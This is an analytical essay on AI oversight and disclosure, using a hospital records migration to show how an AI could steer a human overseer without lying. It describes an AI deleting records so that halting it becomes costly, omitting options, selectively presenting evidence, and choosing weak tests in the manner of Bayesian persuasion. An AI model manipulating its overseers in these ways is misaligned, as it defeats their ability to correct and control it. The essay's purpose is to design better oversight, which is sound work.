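*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) treats vigilance and caution as assumptions about the human and the situation. The AI's own objectives are, in order of priority, deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, limiting its impact and doing its task. Nayebi proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent. An AI can defer perfectly and still do harm if the human approves harmful proposals, so the proof of benefit needs a vigilant human. The penalty for impact uses an imaginary action that leaves the world as it is. This is convenient in a one-round model, but real situations change even when the AI does nothing,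 as when a hospital keeps admitting patients.

### An AI that makes itself indispensable

Suppose the AI has already deleted the old records. Halting would now leave the hospital with only half its records and is worth −20. Then the warning appears, which lowers the value of finishing to −11.4. Before the deletion, the overseer would have compared −11.4 with 0 and halted, but now finishing is better by 8.6. With a chance p of corruption, finishing beats halting if

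10 − 60p > −20,

so the overseer should now accept any chance below 1/2, where the limit used to be 1/6. The AI has made the hospital worse off and turned a no into a yes.

The overseer needs to know about the −20 because it is true and the decision depends on it, but the AI created it. The approval is vigilant, and it passes the full-information test because an overseer who knew everything would also choose finishing over halting. The AI would also satisfy what Carey and Everitt call outperforming shutdown, which requires only that people do at least as well with the AI running as with it shut down. Their definition of non-obstruction extends this requirement to cases where people's values and behaviour change. Non-obstruction doesn't require caution, so an AI can meet it by making itself indispensable.

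The AI does fail the test of caution, because −20 is below 0, but this result depends on when someone sets the zero. If the hospital takes its situation after the deletion as the new neutral level, halting is worth 0 again and the AI counts as cautious. The earlier damage has become the default, as the broken vase did once the door was open.

A hospital can avoid this by fixing the baseline before the job starts. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach to pricing the risks of an AI agent's actions. Its contract specifies in advance what counts as doing nothing in each situation, so the agent's operator can't pick a favorable default after seeing the charge.

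The formula for caution has another weakness. Carey and Everitt describe a cautious AI as one that people can always shut down without loss, but the formula requires this only on average. Suppose an AI deletes the old records in one job out of ten, and in the other nine leaves the hospital slightly better off even if it stops halfway, for a value of 3. The average value of halting is then

0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 3 = 0.7,

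so the AI is cautious even though one hospital in ten can't afford to stop it. A hospital would do better to require that halting be harmless in every job.

The overseer can best prevent all this before the deletion. An overseer who knew that deleting the records would make halting worth −20 would probably have refused, or at least asked for a check first. The AI should therefore report any step that would lower the value of halting, and wait for approval before taking it.

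Carey and Everitt suggest that designers could try to approximate caution by penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. They concede that the exact definitions of vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function, so Armstrong's objection applies here too.

If the deletion has already happened, the −20 is a reason to finish the migration, but the hospital's staff could perhaps finish it without the AI. So the overseer needs to know who deleted the records and whether someone else could take over.

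### Options the overseer never hears about

An AI can mislead by leaving out an option. If it truthfully reports that finishing is worth 4 and halting is worth 0, an overseer who knows of no other option will let it finish. An overseer who also knows about the check will choose it and get 8, after subtracting the 1 that the check uses up. The omission therefore leaves the hospital 4 worse off. The value-of-information formula doesn't correct this, because it selects the best action from an existing list.

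Checking isn't always a safe alternative, because it can rule out other options. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies language-model agents in tasks where reading something can permanently prevent a change the agent needs to make. If a check would rule out an option in a similar way, the AI has to tell the overseer, and also say how much time and other resources the check would take.

Even an AI that mentions every option can mislead the overseer by providing information about only one. A comment under the forum post *How much can value learning be disentangled* gives an example with two options, which can be called A and B:

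| | Overseer's estimate | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 2 | 2/3 |

The overseer is too optimistic about both but correctly prefers B. Now the AI shows the overseer a series of genuine results from B. The estimate for B falls towards 2/3 while the estimate for A stays at 1, so the overseer switches to A and gets 1/2 on average instead of 2/3. This needn't take many results. If the overseer gives the original estimate as much weight as one result, four typical results lower it to

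(2 + 4 × 2/3) / 5 ≈ 0.93,

which is already below 1. The overseer now has more accurate beliefs and makes a worse choice. The commenter would call this manipulation if the AI did it intentionally.

Another participant suggested selecting facts by their value of information. The commenter objected that the AI may already know that a particular set of results will do harm. The full-information test detects the trick, because an overseer with all the facts about both options would choose B. But it works only if the relevance filter includes facts about A, the option the AI didn't discuss.

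In the hospital, the AI could describe every fault in the staff's method of moving records by hand without correcting the overseer's optimistic view of the AI's own method. To prevent this, a hospital could require the AI to report on each serious option in similar depth.

### Which treatments a doctor must mention

The AI has a practically unlimited number of options. It could check one file in ten or one in five, wait an hour or a week, or move the wards in any order. Doctors face a similar problem, and UK law deals with it by limiting what they must disclose.

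Neil McCulloch went into hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, didn't offer him anti-inflammatory drugs, because he wasn't in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, inflammation of the sac around the heart. He had a cardiac arrest and died the day after he left hospital for the second time. His family sued the health board, arguing that Labinjoh should have told him about the drugs. One expert witness testified that doctors usually prescribed them in such cases, even without pain, to reduce the fluid around the heart. Another saw no benefit in them for a patient who wasn't in pain.

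*Montgomery* required doctors to tell patients about reasonable alternatives as well as material risks. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court ruled against the family and held that doctors decide which alternatives are reasonable, using their professional judgement, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports it.

The court imagined a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, each of which some responsible doctors would consider. If the patient's doctor judges that only four are reasonable, and responsible medical opinion supports that judgement, she must describe all four, with their advantages and risks, even if she strongly prefers one. She must also mention having no treatment if that is reasonable. She needn't mention the other six, even if she knows that responsible colleagues would offer them.

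The UK Supreme Court gave several practical reasons. It would be odd to make a doctor present a common treatment as an option when another illness makes it dangerous for that patient. The court also repeated its warning in *Montgomery* against bombarding patients with information. And if judges decided afterwards which treatments were reasonable, doctors couldn't know in advance what to disclose and might list everything to protect themselves.

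The family's lawyers had argued that a doctor who calls a treatment unsuitable is making a value judgement that the patient may not share. They also argued that, under the court's rule, what patients were told would depend on which doctor they saw. In *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments*, Tan considers the decision defensible but criticises the judges for ignoring academic work and *Hii Chii Kok* (2017). In that case, Singapore's highest court had read *Montgomery* as requiring doctors to disclose the alternatives that a reasonable patient, or the particular patient, would want to know about.

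Tan reports that academics also disagree. Some think the choice of treatments should be left to doctors. Others think it is inconsistent to judge the disclosure of risks from the patient's point of view but the disclosure of alternatives from the profession's.

Guildhall Chambers' *Back to the drawing board for patient autonomy* (2023) argues that the decision is unlikely to bring back paternalism, partly because a doctor's judgement must still withstand logical analysis. This requirement protects patients from absurd omissions, but it protects them less when a doctor rejects a treatment because its side effects seem to outweigh a small chance of benefit, since a patient could logically disagree.

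### If the AI draws up the shortlist

An AI in the doctor's role could leave the check off its list of alternatives and defend the omission as professional judgement. The rule in *McCulloch* would then require a responsible body of opinion to support the omission, but it isn't clear whose opinion would count. Doctors have colleagues who learned from different patients and can testify against them, as one expert did in McCulloch's case. A hundred copies of the same AI would probably agree, but they would share the same blind spots, so their agreement would be weak evidence. An AI that benefits from approval also has a reason to list poor alternatives, because they make its own proposal look better.

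Even an honest AI can build values into the shortlist. Suppose a check is impossible tonight, but the AI could move only the tenth of the records that doctors need most urgently. This would bring 3 of the 10 in benefits if the backup is sound, and a tenth of the loss if it is corrupt. If the full loss is 50, the smaller job is worth

0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2.

Finishing is worth 4, so the AI might drop the smaller job from the list as inferior. For an overseer who puts the full loss at 100, finishing is worth −1 and the smaller job is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7, which makes it the best option. If the AI offers this overseer only finishing or halting, the overseer will halt and never learn that the smaller job was better.

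An AI can safely omit options that nobody could carry out, and options that are worse than another on any reasonable view of the stakes. Repeating a completed check with the same tool, for example, might take another hour and reveal nothing new. The AI should name the other options it rejected and give a short reason for each. The hospital can also specify a few options that the AI must always discuss, such as stopping, checking first and handing the job to the staff.

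This list wouldn't overwhelm the overseer the way full descriptions of all ten options might. If six rejected options take a minute to read, and a minute of the overseer's time is worth 0.2 as before, reading the list uses 0.2. Missing an option as good as the check loses 4, so the list is worth reading if there is more than a 5% chance that it contains one.

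## Facts about what other people think

The overseer of the hospital's migration might care about the database administrator's objection for several reasons. The administrator may know a lot about backups, so her opinion is evidence about this one. She may have read the same report as the overseer and drawn a different conclusion, which suggests that one of them has made a mistake. And she may have to work all night if the migration goes ahead, in which case what she wants could matter in itself.

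A perfect check of the backup would show how these reasons differ. If it showed that the backup was sound, her opinion about the backup would add nothing, and it would no longer matter whether the overseer had misread the logs. But if some patients had asked the hospital not to move their psychiatric notes, because more staff can open records on the new system, the check would give the overseer no reason to ignore their request.

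### One opinion and ten copies

Suppose the administrator, relying on things the overseer hasn't seen, objects to 45% of migrations when the backup is corrupt and 20% when it is sound. Her objection is then 0.45 / 0.20 = 2.25 times as likely if this backup is corrupt, so it raises the odds of corruption from 1:9 to 2.25:9, or 1:4. The probability of corruption is now 0.2, which is enough to make the overseer halt.

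If n equally reliable colleagues judge independently and all object, the odds that the backup is corrupt become 2.25ⁿ to 9. But if nine colleagues just forward the administrator's email, they add no evidence, because they would have forwarded it whether or not the backup was corrupt. Most real cases lie in between. Suppose each of the nine repeats the administrator's view 90% of the time and forms an independent view the other 10%. Once she has objected, each of them objects with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.945 if the backup is corrupt and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.92 if it is sound, so each objection multiplies the odds by only about 1.03.

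| Objections | Chance of corruption |
|---|---|
| None heard | 0.10 |
| One | 0.20 |
| Two, independent | 0.36 |
| Ten, independent | 0.997 |
| Ten, nine of them exact copies | 0.20 |
| Ten, nine of them copies 90% of the time | 0.24 |

Nine near-copies move the overseer less than a second independent opinion would.

People's judgments may not be independent even if they never discuss the case, for instance if they learned from the same faulty manual. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) describes how a police briefing that a death was a homicide can influence the crime scene investigator and then the pathologist. Both findings then partly repeat the police theory, though they look like two separate confirmations of it. AI raters may have a similar problem. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found that GPT-5's ratings matched the average human rating about as well as the mean of two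 randomly chosen people's ratings did. Averaging the ratings of more people improved the match substantially, but averaging those of several AI judges improved it only modestly, perhaps because AI judges are less independent of each other than people are.

An overseer can also count the same evidence twice. After the system's warning, the chance of corruption is 0.36. If the administrator objects only because she saw that warning, the chance should stay at 0.36, but an overseer who treated her objection as new evidence would raise it to 0.56. So an AI that reports only that "ten colleagues object" leaves out most of what the overseer needs: what each colleague looked at, how often each has been right, and who had already heard from whom.

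### Disagreement as a sign of error

A colleague's disagreement can matter even when the colleague has no extra evidence. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If both are equally good at arithmetic, each should become much less confident in their answer, although neither has learned anything new about the bill.

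Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) turns this into a rule. When you find that someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself beforehand of being right in a disagreement like this one. Suppose a log entry has only two possible readings. The overseer reads such entries correctly 95% of the time, a colleague does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they disagree, the chance that the overseer is right is

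(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.14 ≈ 0.68.

If two people who disagree are equally reliable and exactly one of them is right, each has a 0.5 probability of being right. Elga argues that someone who favoured their own view over an equal's would, after enough disagreements, conclude that they were the better judge, with no evidence except the disagreements themselves.

Thomas Kelly replied in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that this leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the logs support a 0.1 chance of corruption and the overseer reads them correctly, but an equally experienced colleague misreads them and says 0.3. If they split the difference at 0.2, the overseer halts a job that the evidence supports finishing. Kelly thinks the person who weighed the evidence correctly is entitled to move less, because the logs still count as evidence for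 0.1. But the overseer can't easily use this advice, because a misreading feels just like a correct reading to the person making it.

This dispute matters less to the choice of a relevance filter than how far the test idealises the overseer. Kelly accepts that a peer's disagreement is evidence, so all three philosophers would want the overseer to hear about it. They differ over how much it should change the overseer's view. A perfect reasoner with all the evidence can't have misread it, and would learn nothing from a colleague who had. But V holds the overseer's actual reasoning ability fixed, and an overseer who sometimes misreads logs needs to know when a competent colleague reads them differently.

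### What the people affected want

Whether people copied each other matters much less when the overseer needs to know what they want. Suppose 200 patients sign the same letter, which says that a hospital's new system leaks and asks the hospital not to move their psychiatric notes to it. Their letter is hardly better evidence of a leak than a letter from one patient would be, but it still shows that 200 people don't want their notes moved.

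Wishes can rest on mistakes. If the patients signed because someone told them that insurers could read the notes, the hospital can ask whether they would still object after learning that insurers can't. This applies the full-information test to the patients instead of the overseer. If they still object, the overseer has to decide how much their wishes count, which can't be settled by calculating probabilities. One overseer might count only the distress of being overruled, while another might think that patients have a right to refuse. Neither can apply their view without knowing what the patients want, so a reasonable overseer would give weight to what they want.

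The AI should report these wishes separately from opinions about the backup. An overseer who hears only that "60% of those consulted are opposed" can't tell whether to revise the 0.1, the −50 or neither.

### The case for keeping opinions out

Brandt excluded appeals to prestige from his procedure because, as Sennett explains, he thought prestige could let in other people's values. An overseer who halts the migration because the chief executive looks nervous is responding to rank. This concern justifies leaving out job titles, but not the administrator's record of correct objections, which is an ordinary fact that would be just as useful if she were anonymous.

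In 2015 the US National Commission on Forensic Science, a federal advisory body, defined information as task-relevant if an examiner needs it to draw conclusions from the physical evidence by correctly applying an accepted method. By this definition, a suspect's confession and another examiner's conclusion are irrelevant to comparing two fingerprints, even if both are good evidence of who committed the crime. The court will hear about the confession separately, so if it has also influenced the fingerprint result, the court counts it twice. The definition isn't easy to apply. When Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019) surveyed forensic analysts about which information they considered relevant, the answers varied even within a single discipline.

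The best-known evidence for this policy is *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006). Five fingerprint experts, with an average of 17 years' experience, agreed to let researchers test them secretly at some point in the following year. A colleague then asked each expert to compare two prints, saying they were the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing investigation. Each pair actually came from a real case in which that same expert had judged the prints a match five years earlier. The experts were told to ignore the background story and look only at the prints. One again found a match, three now found a definite non-match, and one said there wasn't enough information to decide.

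Five people is a very small sample, and the story was an unusually strong cue. No comparison group re-examined prints without hearing it, and examiners sometimes reach different conclusions about the same prints anyway (Kassin, Dror and Kukucka, 2013). If the story had been true, it would also have been excellent evidence, since prints that the FBI admits it wrongly matched presumably don't match. But the experts were wrong to let it influence a report that was supposed to be about the prints alone.

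Later studies found smaller or more mixed effects. Dror and Charlton showed six examiners prints they had judged before and told them about a confession or an alibi. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. In 2019 two Innocence Project researchers, Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko, reviewed research across forensic science. All four studies in which practitioners or trainees learned of a previous decision found that it influenced them.

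The influence doesn't always cause errors. In one experiment, fingerprint examiners who learned a famous expert's conclusion gave fewer definite answers and fewer wrong ones than a control group, whereas novices tended to repeat the expert's errors. *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues, 2024) found no effect from hiding case information. *Effects of contextual information during friction ridge examinations* (2025), by OSAC, the US body that develops forensic standards, calls for more research to determine how much context affects examiners' decisions.

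Another person's verdict can also help when it is right. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) showed 195 people videos resembling security footage and asked whether a face belonged to the person they had just seen. Before some decisions, they learned what someone supposedly gifted at recognising faces had concluded. Learning that this person had said "match" made them more accurate and more confident when the faces did match.

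*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) reports that some forensic scientists defend giving examiners information about the case because they say it makes examiners more accurate. William Thompson answers them in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (2023) with a statistical model fitted to data on examiners' accuracy. A suspect's confession, for example, doesn't make two prints any clearer. If it leads an examiner to accept less similarity as a match, more innocent people's prints will be declared matches, and the model shows that even a small shift in the threshold can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

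This argument assumes a division of labour that an overseer may not have. A fingerprint examiner reports to a court, which can combine the report with the other evidence. The hospital's overseer makes the final decision, so if the hospital hides the administrator's objection, nobody will take it into account. The exclusion rule suits the people who advise the overseer much better. An engineer should test the backup without knowing what the administrator thinks, so that the overseer can count their conclusions as two independent opinions.

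### What happens when evaluators see each other's ratings

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime, and paid them for accurate estimates. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw no one else's estimates, while others saw their group's average or every individual estimate. Seeing other people's answers made the estimates converge without making the group more accurate, and people became more confident as they converged. An overseer who consulted such a group would see a strong consensus that was no better as evidence than the group's first estimates.

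Becker, Brackbill and Centola found in 2017 that exchanging estimates made groups more accurate when everyone had similar influence, but not reliably when one person was at the centre of the group. Convergence is hard to interpret outside the laboratory. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that the opinions of reviewers for a machine-learning conference moved closer together after they saw each other's reviews, but the study had no control group, and the reviewers had also read the authors' replies.

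AI systems now do much of this kind of rating, and an earlier rating often remains in the text they read. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had picked that score at random from the failing range, but the models could not tell. Across 192,000 attempted ratings, seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. The share of passes fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1.

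Lowering a rating after an apparently genuine bad score can be reasonable. But a model that treated the earlier score as evidence should react more to a 1 than to a 3.9, and on one creative-writing task GPT-4.1 reacted about equally to both. On a summarising task, the size of the earlier score did make a difference. The experiment's design can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the attempt number.

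Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 marketing messages that people had classified as compliant or not. When GPT-4.1 reviewed messages that an earlier system had misclassified, it corrected 22% of the errors when it couldn't see the earlier label and 11% when it could. On messages that the earlier system had classified correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a false label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. Telling it to disregard such information prevented that loss, but the same instruction didn't help on the scoring task where the researchers tried it.

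*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) separated the effect of opinions on an answer from their effect on the judge. An AI answered a question, saw six invented people's views and answered again. AI judges then rated the new answer with and without seeing those views. On questions about common misconceptions, the average estimated probability that the answer endorsed a particular falsehood was 14% without the six people's views, 9% when all six were right and 33% when all six were wrong.

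The judges reacted in opposite directions to the same information. Mistral-7B tended to rate an unchanged answer higher when the six people were right and lower when they were wrong. Four other judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the reverse. This makes the influence hard to correct, because the right correction for one judge would make another worse. Giving the judges the correct answer worked much better. It raised their average rating of known-correct answers from 3.91 to 4.90 out of 5 and lowered their average rating of known-wrong answers from 2.32 to 1.60.

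### Recording a verdict first

A compromise is to let the overseer see other people's views only after recording a verdict. Forensic laboratories use a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking. As Curley and colleagues describe it, an examiner first records the distinctive features of the crime scene evidence, then sees the suspect's material and documents any change to the original analysis. Guerra and colleagues suggest that AI judges could likewise rate an answer blind, then report whether the discussion behind it changes the rating.

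In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) asked 240 trainee teachers to read 12 classroom scenarios and choose a teaching plan and a reason for it for each. One group recorded its choices before seeing an AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half the recommendations matched an expert panel's answer, and half contained a deliberate error.

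| | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan and reason, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Correct plan and reason, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |

The 16-point gain under misleading advice is large. The one-point loss under good advice wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a larger loss. People who have committed to an answer may be slow to abandon it.

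A trial with doctors suggests this drawback can be real. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with an AI that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. Overall scores were 85% when the AI's opinion came first and 82% when it came second, not a significant difference. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher. The AI alone scored at least as well as the clinicians did with its help, so they had more to gain by following it than by resisting it.

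Whether sequencing pays therefore depends on how often the advice is bad. Using Yan's figures, judging first gains 16.2 points when advice is misleading and loses 1 point when it is good. It improves accuracy on average if the share of misleading advice, m, satisfies

16.2m > 1 × (1 − m),

which means that m is above about 6%. If the loss under good advice were 9 points, as large as the gap in the doctors' trial, m would have to exceed about 36%. An overseer has more reason than most people to judge first, because the AI asking for approval may benefit from misleading them.

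The AI also has to judge a case before it sees anyone else's opinion, and telling it to ignore an opinion it has already seen is a poor substitute. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's view, which was already in its prompt. In a sample of cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared on the AI's list 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% when it hadn't.

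In the hospital, the overseer would first read the evidence about the backup and the wishes of patients and staff, which need not be held back because they are part of what the overseer is deciding about. The overseer would then record a probability of corruption, a verdict and the main reasons. Recording the probability may make it easier to revise the verdict later, since moving from 0.1 to 0.2 feels less like admitting an error than changing a yes to a no. The overseer would see colleagues' verdicts only after this, and would have to give a written reason for any revision.

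This produces two informed verdicts, the first without other people's opinions and the second with them. If both are "finish", it makes no difference whether the relevance filter includes opinions. If the second is "halt", the overseer's written reason determines which verdict to use in the full-information test. The administrator may have pointed out that the backup tool skipped files last month, which is a fact about the backup and belonged in the evidence from the start. She may have found a log entry that the overseer misread, in which case the second verdict corrects the first. She may have given no reason but have a good record, which can justify moving to 0.2. If the overseer can write only that she is senior and seemed upset, the test should use the first verdict.

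## Who decides which facts are relevant

In the hospital, somebody has to arrange for the overseer to hear the database administrator's objection, and somebody has to decide that ten million log lines can stay unread. There are four main candidates for the job.

| Decider | Knows | Wants | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | The most about the job | Perhaps approval | Looks for and reports facts that favour its proposal |
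| The overseer | Their own values and priorities | A sound decision | Never asks about dangers they haven't thought of |
| A third party, or a rule written in advance | Past cases, but little about tonight's | Depends on who appoints or pays them | Leaves out what nobody foresaw |
| Opposing parties | As much as the AI, if they have the same access | To win | Miss the same facts, or persuade without informing |

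### A truthful AI that picks its own tests

An AI that chooses which facts to look for can influence a verdict without lying or hiding anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants a just verdict and convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50 per cent, while the prosecutor always wants a conviction. The prosecutor designs the investigation, for example by choosing whom to question and which forensic tests to order. By law he must report the full result, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

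With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones:

P(points to guilt) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6

P(guilty | points to guilt) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty. She is right about all of the 40% she acquits and half of the 60% she convicts, so she is right 70% of the time. She would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

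The laws of probability require her estimates to average 0.3, as they do here (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). But the prosecutor gains nothing by making her more than 50% sure of guilt, so he makes her 50% sure about as many defendants as he can.

The hospital's AI could do the same. Suppose the system has shown its warning, so the chance of a corrupt backup is 5/14 and the overseer is about to halt the job. The AI offers to run a test and picks one that passes every sound backup and 36% of corrupt ones. The chance of a pass is

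(9 + 0.36 × 5) / 14 = 10.8 / 14 ≈ 0.77,

and after a pass the chance of corruption is 1.8/10.8 = 1/6, just low enough for the overseer to approve. A perfect test would have led to approval only 64% of the time. It would also have been worth about 6.4 to the hospital, whereas the AI's test is worth nothing, because finishing has an expected value of 0 at exactly 1/6.

If only facts the AI knows count as relevant, the AI passes the full-information test, because it knows no more than its weak test revealed. Telling the overseer how the test works doesn't help either, since the judge in the example knew that too. The hospital has to choose the tests itself, or at least find out which better ones the AI could have run. It also can't count on an AI with better goals to be more informative. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing the two parties' preferences closer can reduce how much the sender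 reveals.

### When silence gives the AI away

The listener is in a stronger position when the AI already has the evidence and can only decide whether to show it than when the AI commits to a disclosure scheme before seeing the evidence. *Bayesian persuasion models* (2025), a set of course slides, draws this distinction. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a sceptical listener can force full disclosure in the first case.

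Suppose the AI has a disk reading that it can show or withhold but can't fake. The reading implies a chance of corruption of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 or 0.30, all equally likely, and the AI wants the overseer's estimate to be as low as possible. If the overseer infers nothing from silence, they will use the average, 0.15. An AI with a reading of 0.05 or 0.10 can lower that estimate by showing it. Once the overseer realises this, silence must mean 0.15 or 0.30, which average 0.225, so an AI with 0.15 shows its reading as well. Only an AI with 0.30 stays silent, and the overseer can then infer its reading.

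This depends on several conditions, all of which can fail in oversight. One condition is that the AI cares about the overseer's estimate, not only about approval. The overseer approves at an estimate of 0.15 because the limit is 1/6, so an AI that only wants approval could stay silent whatever its reading. The overseer can prevent this by announcing in advance that they will treat silence as the worst possible reading.

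The overseer must also know that the AI has a reading. Suppose it takes one in only a fifth of jobs, the overseer can't tell which, and the AI withholds only readings of 0.30. After silence, the overseer's estimate is

(0.8 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.30) / (0.8 + 0.05) = 0.135 / 0.85 ≈ 0.16.

That is below 1/6, so the overseer approves even when the AI is hiding a reading that makes finishing worth −8. An overseer who doesn't know which outcome the AI favours has a similar problem, because an AI that favoured halting the job would hide the good readings instead.

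The parties must also be able to show their evidence without spending money or effort. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several informed parties who can reveal evidence to the same listener. When disclosure takes money or effort, each party may reveal less if the others reveal more, and the listener can end up worse off with an additional party. If a hospital adds a second AI to report on the migration, the first one might therefore reveal less.

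Above all, the overseer has to know that there is information that could be left out. For example, an overseer who doesn't know that disks give readings can't conclude anything from a missing disk reading.

### What an overseer can ask

An advantage of letting the overseer decide which facts are relevant is that their questions reflect their own values. Someone who once lost patients' allergy records will ask about allergy records, so no one has to guess that they care. But an overseer won't ask about dangers they haven't thought of. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court ruled that a patient's failure to ask did not excuse her doctor's silence.

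In a set-up called consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer and a less expert judge questions it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this as one condition of a 507-person study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then questioned Claude Opus 4.5, which was assigned to defend one of the statements, and chose again. Questioning didn't help, as they were right 51.3% of the time before the conversation and 48.8% afterwards.

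An AI that has to defend a falsehood in half its conversations is more adversarial than the AIs most overseers will face, but it is a fair model of an AI that pushes for a particular verdict. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in earlier consultancy experiments between people happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

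The overseer could ask an open question, such as "What would I want to know that I haven't asked about?" An honest AI might give a very useful answer. But the AI would again be choosing which facts to report, so the overseer needs another way to check whether the answer is complete.

### A list written before the case

A third party can list the relevant facts before anyone knows which verdict the list will favour. This answers much of the circularity argument and avoids the arrangement in *Bagley*, where prosecutors seeking a conviction decided which of their own evidence was material.

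The European Union's AI Act contains such a list. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires high-risk AI systems to come with instructions that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible" to the organisations that use them. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, how to collect and interpret its logs, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Some items, such as how well the system works for particular groups of people, are required only "when appropriate".

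The company that wants to sell an AI system also writes its instructions, so it is the first to judge which facts are relevant and appropriate. Regulators can challenge that judgement. Article 14, on human oversight, likewise requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's "relevant" capacities and limitations, and relies on the provider to identify suitable oversight measures.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable in July. *Article 13* will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, which include Article 14.

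A tool that only moves records may fall outside the high-risk categories. Even if the rules covered it, they would mostly require facts about the system, not about a particular decision. An overseer might learn from the instructions that the AI usually underestimates corruption in large backups, but wouldn't learn that a disk is failing tonight.

AI developers also write general rules for what their models should disclose in each conversation. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks them to share relevant information unless other considerations outweigh this, such as danger to third parties or a business customer's legitimate reasons. It also says Claude should be proactively transparent with the people responsible for overseeing it about its reasoning, its motivations and the aspects of a situation that matter for safety. The 2025 versions of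 OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding of the truth.

OpenAI's rule resembles the causal criterion, but it concerns a change in what the user believes rather than in the verdict, so it covers a failing disk even if the overseer would approve anyway. Anthropic's rule is closer to the reasons criterion, with exceptions. Both companies wrote their rules in advance, but the model has to decide in each conversation what is relevant or material. An AI with a skewed sense of what matters could sincerely follow either rule and still fail to mention the disk.

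A hospital can leave less to the AI's discretion by listing the facts it wants. It could require the AI to state in every request the chance of failure with a margin of error, any step the staff can't undo, and any test the AI could have run but didn't. The last item would expose the weak test in the persuasion example. But if the AI learns that nobody ever asks about network security, it can comply with the whole list and still omit a security fault. Adding "and anything else that matters" would cover the fault, but the AI would again be deciding which facts matter.

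The hospital could also appoint an auditor to review individual requests. An auditor with access to the logs can notice things that no list mentions, though they will know less than the AI and have less time. Their independence also matters, because an auditor paid by the AI's developer has a reason to find little wrong.

### Two AIs before a judge

Opposing parties can go through the logs as thoroughly as the AI can, and at least one of them has a reason to report what the AI would prefer to leave out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate, in which two equally capable AIs argue for different answers and a human picks the winner. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Each side brings up the facts it expects to help its case, so no one has to draw up a list of relevant facts.

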